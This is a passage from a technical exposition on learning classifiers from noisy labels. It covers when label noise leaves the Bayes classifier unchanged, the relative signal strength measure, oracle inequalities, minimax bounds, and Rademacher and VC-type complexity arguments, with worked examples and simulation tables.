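The noisy Bayes classifier picks class 2, although the diagonal entry of E(x) is the largest in every row and only 12% of the labels of such objects are wrong. This raises the error probability at this point from 0.60 to 0.65. The same noise does not change the prediction for an object with η = (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), whose noisy posterior is (0.63, 0.33, 0.04). Under this noise, class 1 stays ahead of class 2 only if it was more than 2.5 times as likely before the noise.

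Zhu and colleagues prove two theorems that cover the extreme cases. One covers populations in which the features determine the true label, so that the Bayes risk is zero. Immunity then holds if and only if E(x) is diagonally dominant at every x, meaning that the diagonal entry is the unique largest in its row. (Linear algebra textbooks use the term for a stronger condition.) This is because the noisy posterior of an object that certainly belongs to class i is row i of E(x), so the most likely recorded label is the true one exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest. Only the rows for classes that can occur at x need to meet this requirement, because the other rows have no effect. The flip rates of the running example meet it, with rows (0.9, 0.1) for true 0s and (0.6, 0.4) for true 1s if the correct label comes first. They would therefore leave the best classifier unchanged if the score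 determined who had the condition.

The other theorem identifies the matrices that give immunity for every clean distribution. They are exactly those with symmetric noise at each x, meaning that a true label flips with some probability ε(x) below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, and every wrong label is equally likely. The rate ε(x) may vary with x. Earlier work had shown that such noise is sufficient for immunity, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is also necessary.

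Sufficiency follows from the formula for the noisy posterior of class j,

η̃_j(x) = ε(x)/(K − 1) + (1 − Kε(x)/(K − 1)) η_j(x).

The first term is the same for all classes, and the factor in front of η_j(x) is positive as long as ε(x) < (K − 1)/K. The classes therefore keep their order.

To prove the converse, Zhu and colleagues apply E(x) to a few special posteriors. If all classes are equally likely, the recorded classes must tie too, so every column of E(x) sums to 1. Next, let class i be impossible and the others equally likely. The others must remain tied, so the off-diagonal entries of row i must be equal. Since every row and every column sums to 1, all off-diagonal entries of E(x) must then be the same. Finally, if an object's class is certain, that class must remain the most likely after the noise, so the diagonal entries must be larger than the rest. Exact ties are rare in practice,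 but the argument does not depend on them, because even slight unevenness in the errors reverses the order of two classes that are close enough to a tie.

With K = 2, the theorem reduces to the case of equal flip rates below 1/2, which Menon and colleagues treat. The annotator who guesses from the score does not contradict the theorem, because that annotator's flip rates are tied to one particular posterior and would change the best classifier in a population with a different posterior.

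### The threshold at (K − 1)/K

Under symmetric noise, the Bayes classifier stays the same up to a noise rate of (K − 1)/K, then changes for every input. With ten classes, the threshold is 90%. If 85% of the labels are wrong, the correct label still appears 15% of the time and each wrong label about 9.4% of the time, so the correct label remains the most common. At 90%, every label appears equally often and the noisy labels contain no information about the class. Beyond 90%, the correct label is the rarest, and f̃* picks the class that is least likely to be right.

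Oyen and colleagues had derived the same threshold, (K − 1)/K, earlier. In their formula, accuracy falls smoothly and reaches half its noise-free value at this threshold, because the formula replaces the maximum over classes with a smooth approximation. They note that the threshold is 99.9% for a data set with 1,000 classes, such as the image collection ImageNet, but warn that it can be as low as 50% for class-dependent noise. The immunity theorem for zero Bayes risk explains the difference. If the errors from a class spread evenly over s other classes, the true label remains the most probable only while 1 − ε > ε/s, or ε < s/(s + 1). This limit is 90% for nine other classes but 50% if all errors go to a single one.

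Zhu and colleagues tested the threshold in two simulations with symmetric noise, measuring accuracy on clean labels and averaging over five runs. In the first, where the best possible accuracy is about 92.1%, they drew 200 points from each of two Gaussian clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier. In the second, they trained a small convolutional neural network on MNIST, a ten-class dataset of handwritten digits.

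| Wrong labels | Accuracy, two clouds (threshold 50%) | Accuracy, MNIST (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| 45% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.0% |
| 55% | 20.4% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 91.3% |
| 85% | 8.5% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

Both collapses occur where the theory predicts. Past the threshold, the classifiers do worse than chance, as expected if they have learned f̃*. With every label flipped, the logistic regression had 7.9% accuracy, which is 100% minus its 92.1% accuracy on clean data.

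The decline just before the threshold comes from estimation error, not noise bias, because f̃* and f* still agree there. As the noise grows, the correct label's lead shrinks steadily, and a fixed number of examples identifies it less reliably. The runs with two clouds show this most clearly. At 45% noise, one run reached 92.6% while another fell to 59.8%. At 50% the labels are pure noise, so the average of 65.1% is due to chance in a small number of runs. There may be only four distinct runs, because two of the five have identical results at every noise rate.

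Human labeling errors are not symmetric, so the theorems do not guarantee immunity to them. Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of such errors on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labeled by human annotators, whose noisiest version has 40% wrong labels. They trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and one on the noisy labels, using image features from a pretrained network, and treated the predicted probabilities as estimates of η and η̃. From these estimates, they conjecture that the clean and noisy Bayes classifiers disagree on at most about 4% of images. The margin never exceeds 1, so the noise bias would then be at most about 0.04.

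## From risk on noisy labels to risk on clean labels

Training on noisy labels reduces the noisy risk, but users of a classifier care about its clean risk. How tightly a small noisy excess risk limits the clean excess risk depends on how much the noise shrinks the posterior's margin at each point. In the simplest case, the noise shrinks the margin by the same factor everywhere, and that factor converts one excess risk into the other.

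### When one conversion factor is enough

Under symmetric noise with ρ < 1/2, the noisy risk is R̃(f) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R(f), and f̃* equals f*. Subtracting the same equation for f* removes the constant ρ and leaves

R(f) − R(f*) = [R̃(f) − R̃(f̃*)] / (1 − 2ρ).

This equality holds for every classifier. The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ) is 2.5 when 30% of the labels flip and 10 when 45% flip. The noisy excess risk of ERM typically shrinks like 1/√n, so the same guarantee on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples. That is 6.25 times as many at 30% noise and 100 times as many at 45%. For K classes, the same calculation gives the factor 1/(1 − Kρ/(K − 1)). With ten classes and half the labels wrong, this factor is only 2.25.

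Cannings and colleagues extend this to flip rates that vary with x and with the true label. Their Theorem 1 rests on a rearrangement of the identity for unequal flip rates:

2η̃(x) − 1 = (2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))(1 − a(x)),

where

a(x) = (ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x))].

If the flip rates add up to less than 1, the two Bayes classifiers agree wherever a(x) < 1, which is the condition for agreement given earlier. A bound on excess risk needs some room to spare. Suppose that there are constants ρ* < 1/2 and a* < 1 such that, at almost every x with η(x) ≠ 1/2, the flip rates sum to at most 2ρ* and a(x) is at most a*. Then every classifier f satisfies

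R(f) − R(f*) ≤ [R̃(f) − R̃(f̃*)] / [(1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)].

The assumptions make the noisy margin |2η̃(x) − 1| at least (1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*) times the clean margin |2η(x) − 1| at each point. The two Bayes classifiers agree, so f disagrees with both at the same points. Integrating each margin over those points gives the corresponding excess risk, so the clean excess risk is at most 1/((1 − 2ρ*)(1 − a*)) times the noisy one. If the two flip rates are equal, a* can be 0, and the factor is again 1/(1 − 2ρ*).

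In the running example, the flip rates are 0.4 for true 1s and 0.1 for true 0s. If the population has no scores between 0.5 and 0.9, a(x) = 0.6/(2x − 1) is largest at x = 0.9, where it equals 0.75, so the factor is 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8. At that score the clean margin is 0.8 and the noisy margin is only 0.1. If the population also includes scores just above 0.8, the best classifier stays the same, but the factor grows without limit as those scores approach 0.8. This happens because a single factor for the whole population has to hold at its worst point, however rare that point is.

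### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the conversion separately at each point. They define the relative signal strength at x as

M(x) = min over classes j of [max η̃(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max η(x) − η_j(x)],

where max η(x) is the largest clean posterior at x, max η̃(x) is the largest noisy one, and 0/0 counts as infinity. The denominator is the lead of the most likely true class over class j, and the numerator is the lead of the most likely recorded class over j. The minimum picks out the wrong answer that the noise makes most tempting.

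In one of their examples, the true class is certainly 2, so η = (0, 1, 0), and the recorded labels have η̃ = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Class 2 leads class 1 by 1 on clean labels and by 0.3 on noisy ones, a ratio of 0.3. Its lead over class 3 falls from 1 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.5. Comparing class 2 with itself gives 0/0, so the relative signal strength is the smaller of the other two ratios, 0.3. If instead η̃ = (0, 0, 1), the most likely recorded class is 3. Its noisy lead over itself is 0, while class 2's clean lead over it is 1, so the ratio for class 3 is 0 and the signal strength is 0.

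Zhu and colleagues show that, apart from ties, M(x) = 0 exactly where f̃* and f* disagree. With two classes the definition reduces to a ratio of margins,

M(x) = max{(η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2), 0},

and it is infinite where η(x) = 1/2, because no prediction there adds to the excess risk. In the running example, M(x) is 0.8 at a score of 0 and grows without limit as the score approaches 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.8 it is 0. Above 0.8 it becomes positive again but reaches only 0.2 at a score of 1.

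Relative signal strength can be higher for a noisy posterior that is farther from the clean one. Zhu and colleagues compare two noisy versions of the clean posterior η = (0.05, 0.70, 0.25). The first, (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), is much closer to η, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.03 against 0.32 (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). But the second, (0.25, 0.70, 0.05), has the higher signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67. Swapping the probabilities of two unlikely classes, as the second version does, changes the distribution a lot but hardly affects the choice of the best class.

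The signal strength can also exceed 1. An annotator who always records the more likely class is wrong whenever the less likely one occurs, but all of these labels match the predictions of f*. Cannings and colleagues prove that noise can help a learner for this reason. Under their model of mislabelling by resemblance, described earlier, they compare a k-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, adjusting k to the noise. With d ≥ 5 features and some smoothness conditions, the ratio of the noisy-label classifier's excess risk to the clean-label classifier's tends to s^(−8/(d+4)), where s is the relative signal strength at the boundary. For d = 5, noisy labels with s = 1.2 reduce the excess risk by about 15%, while symmetric noise of 30%, which has s = 0.4, multiplies the excess risk by about 2.3.

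### The oracle inequality

The main tool of Zhu and colleagues is a bound that holds for every classifier f, every noise pattern and every κ > 0:

R(f) − R(f*) ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (1/κ)[R̃(f) − R̃(f̃*)].

The proof starts from the clean excess risk, which is the integral over the population of max η(x) − η_f(x)(x), the gap between the best class and the class f chose. It then splits the population into points with M(x) ≤ κ, where the signal is weak, and points with M(x) > κ, where it is strong.

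The lead at a weak-signal point is a difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. Together, these points therefore contribute at most their total probability, P(M(X) ≤ κ).

At a strong-signal point, apply the definition of M(x) to the class j = f(x). The minimum over all classes exceeds κ, so the ratio for this particular class does too, and

max η(x) − η_f(x)(x) ≤ (1/κ)[max η̃(x) − η̃_f(x)(x)].

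If the ratio is 0/0, the left side is 0 and the inequality holds. We then integrate both sides over the strong-signal points. The right side is never negative, so extending its integral to the whole population cannot decrease it, and the extended integral is the noisy excess risk divided by κ. Adding the two contributions gives the bound.

The inequality holds for every κ, so it holds for the κ that minimizes the right side. It is called an "oracle inequality" because only someone who knew both posteriors could choose that κ. A larger κ reduces the conversion factor 1/κ but classifies more points as having a weak signal. Cannings and colleagues had proved a similar bound for two classes, assuming that f̃* and f* agree; their κ is the inverse of this one. Their more general version, described earlier, adds the noise bias to the bound, whereas Zhu and colleagues include any disagreement between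 f̃* and f* in the probability of a weak signal.

### Upper and lower bounds

To turn the oracle inequality into a guarantee for learning, Zhu and colleagues define the class Π(ε, κ), which contains every problem in which the signal strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the population. Here ε is a share of objects, not a noise rate. For any problem in this class, the inequality bounds the clean excess risk by ε plus the noisy excess risk divided by κ.

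For noise-ignorant ERM, standard learning theory bounds the expected noisy excess risk by a multiple of √(V/n), where V is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for several classes. This requires F to contain f̃*. The expected clean excess risk is then at most

ε + Õ((1/κ)√(V/n)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The explicit form of the second term is (16/κ)√((V log n + 2V log K + 4)/(2n)). With ten classes, V = 10 and κ = 0.5, it is still about 0.31 at a million examples, so the formula is a guide to the rate and not a forecast of accuracy.

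The lower bound concerns every learning rule that sees only noisy labels, including rules that try to correct for the noise. For each such rule, some problem in Π(ε, κ) has an expected excess risk of at least

((K − 1)/K)ε + Ω((1/κ)√(1/n)),

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of", for large enough n. The proof constructs a population with only V + 1 distinct feature values.

One of these values, x₀, has probability ε. The true class at x₀ is certain, but the recorded label is 1 whatever that class is, so the data contain no information about it. If we draw the true class uniformly at random from the K classes, any prediction at x₀ is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The average loss at x₀ over the K possible classes is therefore (K − 1)/K, so for at least one class the learner's expected loss there is at least that large.

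At the next V − 1 values only classes 1 and 2 occur. The noisy posterior of class 1 is either 1/2 + c or 1/2 − c, chosen by a separate coin toss at each value. The clean posterior differs from 1/2 in the same direction but by c/κ, so the relative signal strength is κ (in the proof, slightly more). The learner has to infer the direction at each value from the recorded labels. Zhu and colleagues make c proportional to 1/√n, which is small enough to leave every direction in doubt. This is the usual proof of a lower bound for classification with correct labels, except that each mistake adds 1/κ times as much to the clean risk as to the noisy risk.

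The last value has the remaining probability. The published formula for its clean posterior exceeds 1 when κ < 1. This is easily fixed by making both the true and the recorded label certain there, since the proof does not count mistakes at that value. When κ < 1/4, the theorem also needs n to be at least of order V/κ² to keep the lean c/κ within the range of a probability, but it omits this condition.

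The upper and lower bounds differ by ε/K in the term that does not shrink with more data. Zhu and colleagues explain that a learner who knew which points had a weak signal could guess at random there and achieve ((K − 1)/K)ε, but noise-ignorant ERM lacks this information. The remaining terms depend on κ, V and n in the same way up to logarithms, but their constants differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

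### When the signal fades gradually

The class Π(ε, κ) treats a point with a weak signal like one with no signal at all. With enough data, however, a learner will find the right prediction wherever M(x) is positive, even if it is tiny. Zhu and colleagues therefore also consider problems that satisfy

P(M(X) ≤ κ) ≤ C κ^α + ε for every κ > 0.

This smooth margin condition is modeled on Tsybakov's condition for clean labels, which limits how many objects have a posterior close to 1/2. Here ε can equal the probability that f̃* and f* disagree, and α describes how quickly the weakly informative points thin out.

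Substituting the condition into the oracle inequality bounds the excess risk by ε + Cκ^α + s/κ, where s is the bound on the noisy excess risk, of order √(V/n). Lowering κ shrinks the middle term and raises the last one. They balance when κ is proportional to s^(1/(1+α)), and both are then of order s^(α/(1+α)). The excess risk is therefore at most

ε + Õ(n^(−α/(2+2α))).

The second term shrinks like n^(−1/4) for α = 1 and like n^(−1/3) for α = 2, and its rate approaches the usual n^(−1/2) as α grows. The learner does not need to know α or κ, because κ appears only in the analysis. Zhu and colleagues found that their estimates of the signal strength on CIFAR-10N, the photographs with human labelling errors, fit a condition of this form.

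The running example satisfies this condition with ε = 0.3, α = 1 and C = 1. For κ below 0.2, the weak-signal points are the scores from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.15/(0.5 − κ). This interval has length 0.3 at κ = 0, and for small κ the increase in its length is roughly proportional to κ.

### How loose the bound is

In the running example, the bound cannot fall below 0.3, although the noise bias is only 0.09. This is because the oracle inequality counts each object with a score between 0.5 and 0.8 as 1, whereas the clean margin for those objects averages 0.3.

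An exact conversion is possible for the running example. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, consider a learner who trains on a mixture of data from the population of interest and data from another source. For given populations and mixing weights, they compute the largest excess risk on the population of interest that is compatible with a given excess risk on the mixture. The running example is such a mixture, in which half of the labels are correct and the other half are 1 with probability 0.2 regardless of the score. True 1s then flip with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and true 0s with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which are the example's flip rates.

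Their worst classifier first makes every mistake that costs nothing on the mixture, which here means following f̃* between 0.5 and 0.8. It then spends its allowance of noisy excess risk where each unit buys the most clean excess risk, starting with the scores just above 0.8, where the noisy margin is close to zero. For a noisy excess risk t of at most 0.02, the largest clean excess risk is (0.3 + √(2t))². (Chen and Feng use the hinge loss, under which the excess risk of a classifier that outputs only −1 or 1 is twice as large, so we have halved their figures.)

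| Learned cutoff | Noisy excess risk | Clean excess risk | Largest possible at that noisy excess risk | Oracle inequality, best κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Among classifiers with a noisy excess risk of 0.005, a cutoff of 0.9 has the highest clean excess risk. Because of the square root in the formula, clean excess risk can rise fastest when noisy excess risk is near zero, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

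Most of the bound's looseness comes from ignoring the margin. With two classes, the proof of the oracle inequality still works if we replace the probability of the weak-signal points with the integral of |2η(x) − 1| over them. With the best κ, this lowers the bound from 0.42 to 0.19 when the noisy excess risk is 0.005, and from 0.30 to 0.09 when it is zero. Computing the tighter bound requires the clean margins, which a learner with only noisy labels does not know.

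A simulation in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) shows the same effect. A predictor retrieves labelled examples from a large corpus whose label probabilities are the reverse of the true ones on a chosen share of the feature space. The error rises almost linearly with that share, but the excess is only about 0.31 when the share reaches 100%. This is the average clean margin, 1 − 2R(f*), because a classifier that always contradicts f* has risk 1 − R(f*). A bound that counted probability alone would give an excess of 1.

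### What minimax optimality implies

Since the two bounds nearly match, Zhu and colleagues call noise-ignorant ERM nearly minimax optimal. A learning rule is minimax optimal for a class of problems if no other rule has a smaller worst-case excess risk over the class. Optimality here therefore concerns the worst case in the class Π(ε, κ), which may be very different from the problem at hand.

The running example belongs to Π(0.375, 0.1), for which the lower bound is at least 0.1875. Every learning rule has an excess risk that large on some problem in the class, but on this one the excess risk of noise-ignorant ERM tends to 0.09. A learner who knows the flip rates can do better still by correcting the cutoff to 0.5.

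This does not contradict the lower bound, because the corrected rule fails elsewhere in the class. A rule that uses only the data cannot distinguish the running example from the second population, which is correctly labelled and has true posterior 0.1 + 0.5x. A cutoff of 0.8 has an excess risk of 0.09 in the running example and zero in the second population, while a cutoff of 0.5 has zero and 0.045, respectively.

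If a learner knows that one of these two populations is the true one but not which, the cutoff with the smallest worst-case excess risk is about 0.62, and its excess risk is about 0.015 in both populations. Noise-ignorant ERM is far from minimax optimal for this class of two problems. Its near-optimality over Π(ε, κ) depends on how large that class is, since it allows any relation between true and recorded labels on a share ε of the population. Any assumption that rules out some of these relations can make another method better than ERM.

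Extra data can make it possible to avoid the lower bound, as extra assumptions can, because the bound covers only rules trained on noisy labels alone. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) adds a small sample with audited, correct labels. If the flip rates depend on x, how fast its error bound shrinks depends on the size of the audited sample, because only that sample can be used to estimate how the noise varies.

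### Bounds that use the noise level

Im and Grigas's upper bound, 3Cρ + 4G(n), and lower bound, ρ/16, depend on the noise through ρ, a cap on the sum of the two flip probabilities at any x. Bounds based on ρ can differ greatly from those based on relative signal strength. If 45% of all labels flip at random, ρ is 0.9, and for the 0-1 loss the irreducible term 3Cρ is 2.7, so the upper bound is vacuous. But the relative signal strength is 0.1 everywhere, so ε is zero for any κ below 0.1, and noise-ignorant ERM approaches the best possible risk. Im and Grigas acknowledge that their irreducible term can be zero in special cases such as this one.

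A cap on the noise level is still informative, because it limits how costly a disagreement can be. In the lower-bound construction of Zhu and colleagues, every object at x₀ carries the label 1 regardless of its true class, so with two classes the flip probabilities there sum to 1. Im and Grigas exclude such noise by requiring ρ < 1. At a point where f̃* and f* disagree, the condition for agreement fails, and rearranging it shows that the clean margin is at most

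|ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| / (1 − ρ₀(x) − ρ₁(x)) ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ).

The noise bias is therefore at most the probability that f̃* and f* disagree, multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.1 and the two classifiers disagree on 30% of objects, the bias is at most 0.033. The disagreement probability alone and the term 3Cρ each give a limit of 0.3. In the running example ρ is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1 and the cap alone does not improve on the disagreement probability. The actual flip rates limit the margin to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the bias to 0.18.

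Im and Grigas's lower bound also holds under assumptions that make problems with constant flip rates solvable. Their two populations satisfy a margin condition on the clean posterior, and both include anchor points, which are feature values where the true label is certain. If the flip rates are constant, a learner can estimate them from the recorded labels at the anchor points and then correct for them. If the rates vary with x, the learner can estimate them this way only at the anchor points.

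### Posterior drift and the relative signal exponent

Zhu and colleagues also describe label noise without a transition matrix, as a case of posterior drift. A learner trains on data from a source distribution, here the noisy one, and makes predictions for a target distribution, here the clean one. Both have the same distribution of features but different label probabilities given those features. The two descriptions are equivalent because any noisy posterior η̃(x) can arise from any clean one. If every row of the matrix E(x) equals η̃(x), the recorded label has that posterior and does not depend on the true label.

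An earlier measure of signal strength comes from this literature. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume that the two Bayes classifiers agree and that

|η̃(x) − 1/2| ≥ C|η(x) − 1/2|^γ

at every x, for some constant C > 0. The number γ is the relative signal exponent. For γ = 1, the condition means that the relative signal strength is at least C everywhere. For γ > 1, the signal strength may fall to zero as the clean posterior approaches 1/2. For γ < 1, it must grow without limit there, so the noisy labels separate the classes more sharply near the boundary than the clean ones do.

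Cai and Wei use crowdsourcing to motivate the assumption that the Bayes classifiers agree, since workers should do no better than experts but no worse than random guessing. That condition does not guarantee agreement. In the running example, the annotators label at least 60% of each class correctly, but f̃* and f* disagree on 30% of objects.

Under their assumptions there is no noise bias, and γ determines how much a noisy label is worth. Let n_P be the number of noisy examples, n_Q the number of clean ones, d the number of features and β (at most 1) a measure of the smoothness of the clean posterior. If α is the exponent of Tsybakov's margin condition for the clean posterior, the best achievable worst-case excess risk is of order

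(n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The noisy sample is thus equivalent to n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) clean examples, up to a constant factor. For γ = 1 the exponent is 1, and noise affects only the constant. With β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 2, the exponent is 2/3, so a million noisy labels are equivalent to roughly ten thousand clean ones.

Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, study the case closest to noise-ignorant learning, where there are no clean examples. They find that the rate also depends on how smooth the noisy posterior is. If it is not much smoother than the clean one, the rate above applies with n_Q = 0. If its smoothness exceeds a threshold that depends on γ, their nearest-neighbour classifier converges faster, because averaging over neighbours distorts a smooth posterior less.

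The relative signal exponent accounts for the fact that mistakes near the boundary add little clean excess risk, which the oracle inequality ignores. Suppose scores are uniform, η(x) = x, and the noisy margin shrinks quadratically, with |η̃(x) − 1/2| = 2|x − 1/2|² on the same side of 1/2. Then γ = 2, and the relative signal strength is 2|x − 1/2|, which is at most κ with probability κ. For a noisy excess risk of t, the oracle inequality gives a bound of κ + t/κ, whose minimum over κ is 2√t. But the signal is weak only where the clean margin is also small, and the largest possible clean excess risk is 2(3t/8)^(2/3). For t = 0.001, this is about 0.010, while the bound is 0.063.

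The exponent gives this precision only when the two Bayes classifiers agree. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) notes that earlier models of posterior drift leave the Bayes classifier unchanged, and it studies drift of the decision rule itself. Relative signal strength also covers that case, because it is zero at points where the classifiers disagree.

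## Estimation error from a finite noisy sample

Let f̂ again be the classifier that ERM picks from n noisy examples, and let g be the classifier in F with the lowest noisy risk. The difference R̃(f̂) − R̃(g) depends on which examples are in the sample, and it shrinks as n grows. The usual way to bound it is to bound the largest gap between the empirical risk and the noisy risk over all classifiers in F.

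### The largest gap between empirical and true risk

Write R̂(f) for the share of the n recorded labels that f gets wrong, and Δ for the largest value of |R̂(f) − R̃(f)| over F. Since R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(g), the noisy excess risk of f̂ over g is, as before, at most

[R̃(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(g) − R̃(g)] ≤ 2Δ.

The true labels do not appear in this argument, so it holds for any kind of label noise.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches the minimum. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call the gap between the final empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk in F the optimisation error. This error adds to 2Δ, and it can be hard to remove with the 0-1 loss. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's proof that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the sample is NP-hard even for monotone conjunctions, which predict 1 when every feature on some list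 is present.

### Hoeffding's inequality and finite classes

For a classifier f fixed in advance, R̂(f) is an average of n independent variables, each 0 or 1, with mean R̃(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

P(|R̂(f) − R̃(f)| ≥ ξ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nξ²).

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most 1.3%.

The inequality does not apply directly to f̂, because ERM chose f̂ for its low error on these same examples. The union bound deals with this by requiring all the gaps to be small at once. If F has M classifiers, the probability that at least one gap reaches ξ is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities, 2M exp(−2nξ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ξ gives

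Δ ≤ √(log(2M/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ,

which is the bound of Rigollet and Weed given earlier.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, so it does not apply to time series, which need other tools. It also does not apply when an adversary picks which labels to flip after seeing earlier examples. However, Diochnos shows that ERM does not need more examples against such an adversary than under symmetric noise, provided the true labels are deterministic.

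### Symmetrisation

If F is infinite, the sum in the union bound is infinite too. Only finitely many labellings of the n sample points are possible, but the union bound can't be applied directly to one classifier per labelling, because the sample determines these classifiers and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to classifiers fixed in advance. Symmetrisation avoids this problem by replacing the unknown risk R̃(f) with random signs.

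The one-sided gap G is the largest value of R̃(f) − R̂(f) over F. Changing one of the n examples changes each R̂(f), and therefore G, by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which generalises Hoeffding's to functions with this property, implies that G exceeds its average by more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The remaining step is to bound the average of G.

Imagine a second, independent sample of n noisy examples, known as a ghost sample, and let R̂′(f) be the empirical risk on it. Since R̃(f) is the average of R̂′(f) over ghost samples, G is the maximum over f of an average of R̂′(f) − R̂(f). The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, because in the second case the best f may differ from one ghost sample to the next. So

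E[G] ≤ E[max over f of (R̂′(f) − R̂(f))].

Let ℓᵢ(f) be 1 if f gets the i-th example of the real sample wrong and 0 otherwise, and define ℓᵢ′(f) the same way for the ghost sample. Then R̂′(f) − R̂(f) is the average of ℓᵢ′(f) − ℓᵢ(f) over i. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the i-th term but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because both examples come from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each term by a separate fair coin toss, σᵢ = +1 or −1, without changing the expectation.

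Finally, the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can separate the ghost terms from the real ones. The signs −σᵢ have the same distribution as σᵢ, which makes the two parts equal, and

E[G] ≤ 2 Rad(F), where Rad(F) = E[max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓᵢ(f)].

Rad(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the class under this loss. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a version of the argument verified by the proof checker Lean. It distinguishes two definitions of Rademacher complexity, with and without an absolute value around the sum. The definition without the absolute value is enough for ERM. Since g does not depend on the sample, R̂(g) − R̃(g) has expectation zero, and the expected noisy excess risk of f̂ over g is at most 2 Rad(F).

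For the 0-1 loss and two classes, the labels drop out of the definition. An error indicator equals ỹᵢ + (1 − 2ỹᵢ)f(xᵢ), where ỹᵢ is the recorded label. The first part does not depend on f, and its product with σᵢ averages to zero. The factor 1 − 2ỹᵢ is +1 or −1, so multiplying a fair random sign by it yields another fair random sign. Hence

Rad(F) = E[max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

Label noise therefore has no effect on the Rademacher complexity. Rad(F) equals 1/2 minus the average training error that ERM would reach if all the labels were replaced by coin tosses. A class that can reproduce any labels has complexity 1/2, so its bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is useless. Some deep networks are close to this case.

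For the cutoff rules of the running example, the sum of the random signs above the cutoff follows a random walk as the cutoff moves. The maximum of this walk averages about 0.8√n, so Rad(F) is about 0.8/√n. With 1,000 examples, the best cutoff gets about 47.5% of coin-toss labels wrong on average, so Rad(F) is about 0.025 and the expected noisy excess risk is at most about 0.05.

The definition averages over samples, but a learner can also estimate the complexity from the features of a single sample. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a bound that uses this estimate. The bound is slightly looser because the estimate varies from sample to sample.

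### VC and Natarajan dimension

For fixed sample points, the classifiers in F produce some number M of distinct labellings, and the union-bound argument now works because only the signs are random. This step is Massart's lemma, and for classifiers with values 0 and 1 it gives

Rad(F) ≤ √(log M / 2n).

A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (en/V)^V labellings of n ≥ V points, which is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible labellings when n is much larger than V. The logarithm of this bound, V log(en/V), grows slowly with n, and Massart's lemma then bounds the complexity by √(V log(en/V)/(2n)). The cutoff rules produce only 1,001 labellings of 1,000 points, so applying the lemma to that count gives 0.059, more than twice the true value of 0.025. The bound is loose because the lemma doesn't account for similarity between labellings, and neighbouring cutoffs disagree on just one point.

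Chaining recovers most of this loss and removes the logarithm. It approximates each classifier by a sequence of representatives on finer and finer grids and applies Massart's lemma to the differences between successive representatives, which are small and fluctuate little. In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) recall that if the Bayes classifier belongs to F, the expected excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times √(V/n), and that for 2 ≤ V ≤ n no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With noisy labels, this Bayes classifier is f̃*. The VC dimension is therefore the right measure of size when the distribution is unrestricted, according to *Localization of VC Classes* (2016).

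With K > 2 classes, the Natarajan dimension plays the role of the VC dimension. A function class Natarajan-shatters a set of points if there are two labellings of the set that differ at every point such that, for every subset, some function in the class matches the first labelling on the subset and the second on the rest. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. With two classes, the two labellings must be opposites, so the Natarajan dimension equals the VC dimension.

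For example, suppose two cutoffs divide a score into low, medium and high. Two points can be shattered using the labellings (low, medium) and (medium, high), because suitable cutoffs produce all four mixtures: (low, medium), (low, high), (medium, medium) and (medium, high). Shattering three points would require at least four ordered categories, so the dimension is 2.

With K categories, a hypothesis class of Natarajan dimension V can label n points in at most n^V K^(2V) ways. The logarithm of this number is V log n + 2V log K, which gives those terms in Zhu and colleagues' upper bound. For fixed V, the number of categories therefore enters through a logarithm, although V itself often grows with K.

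### Contraction

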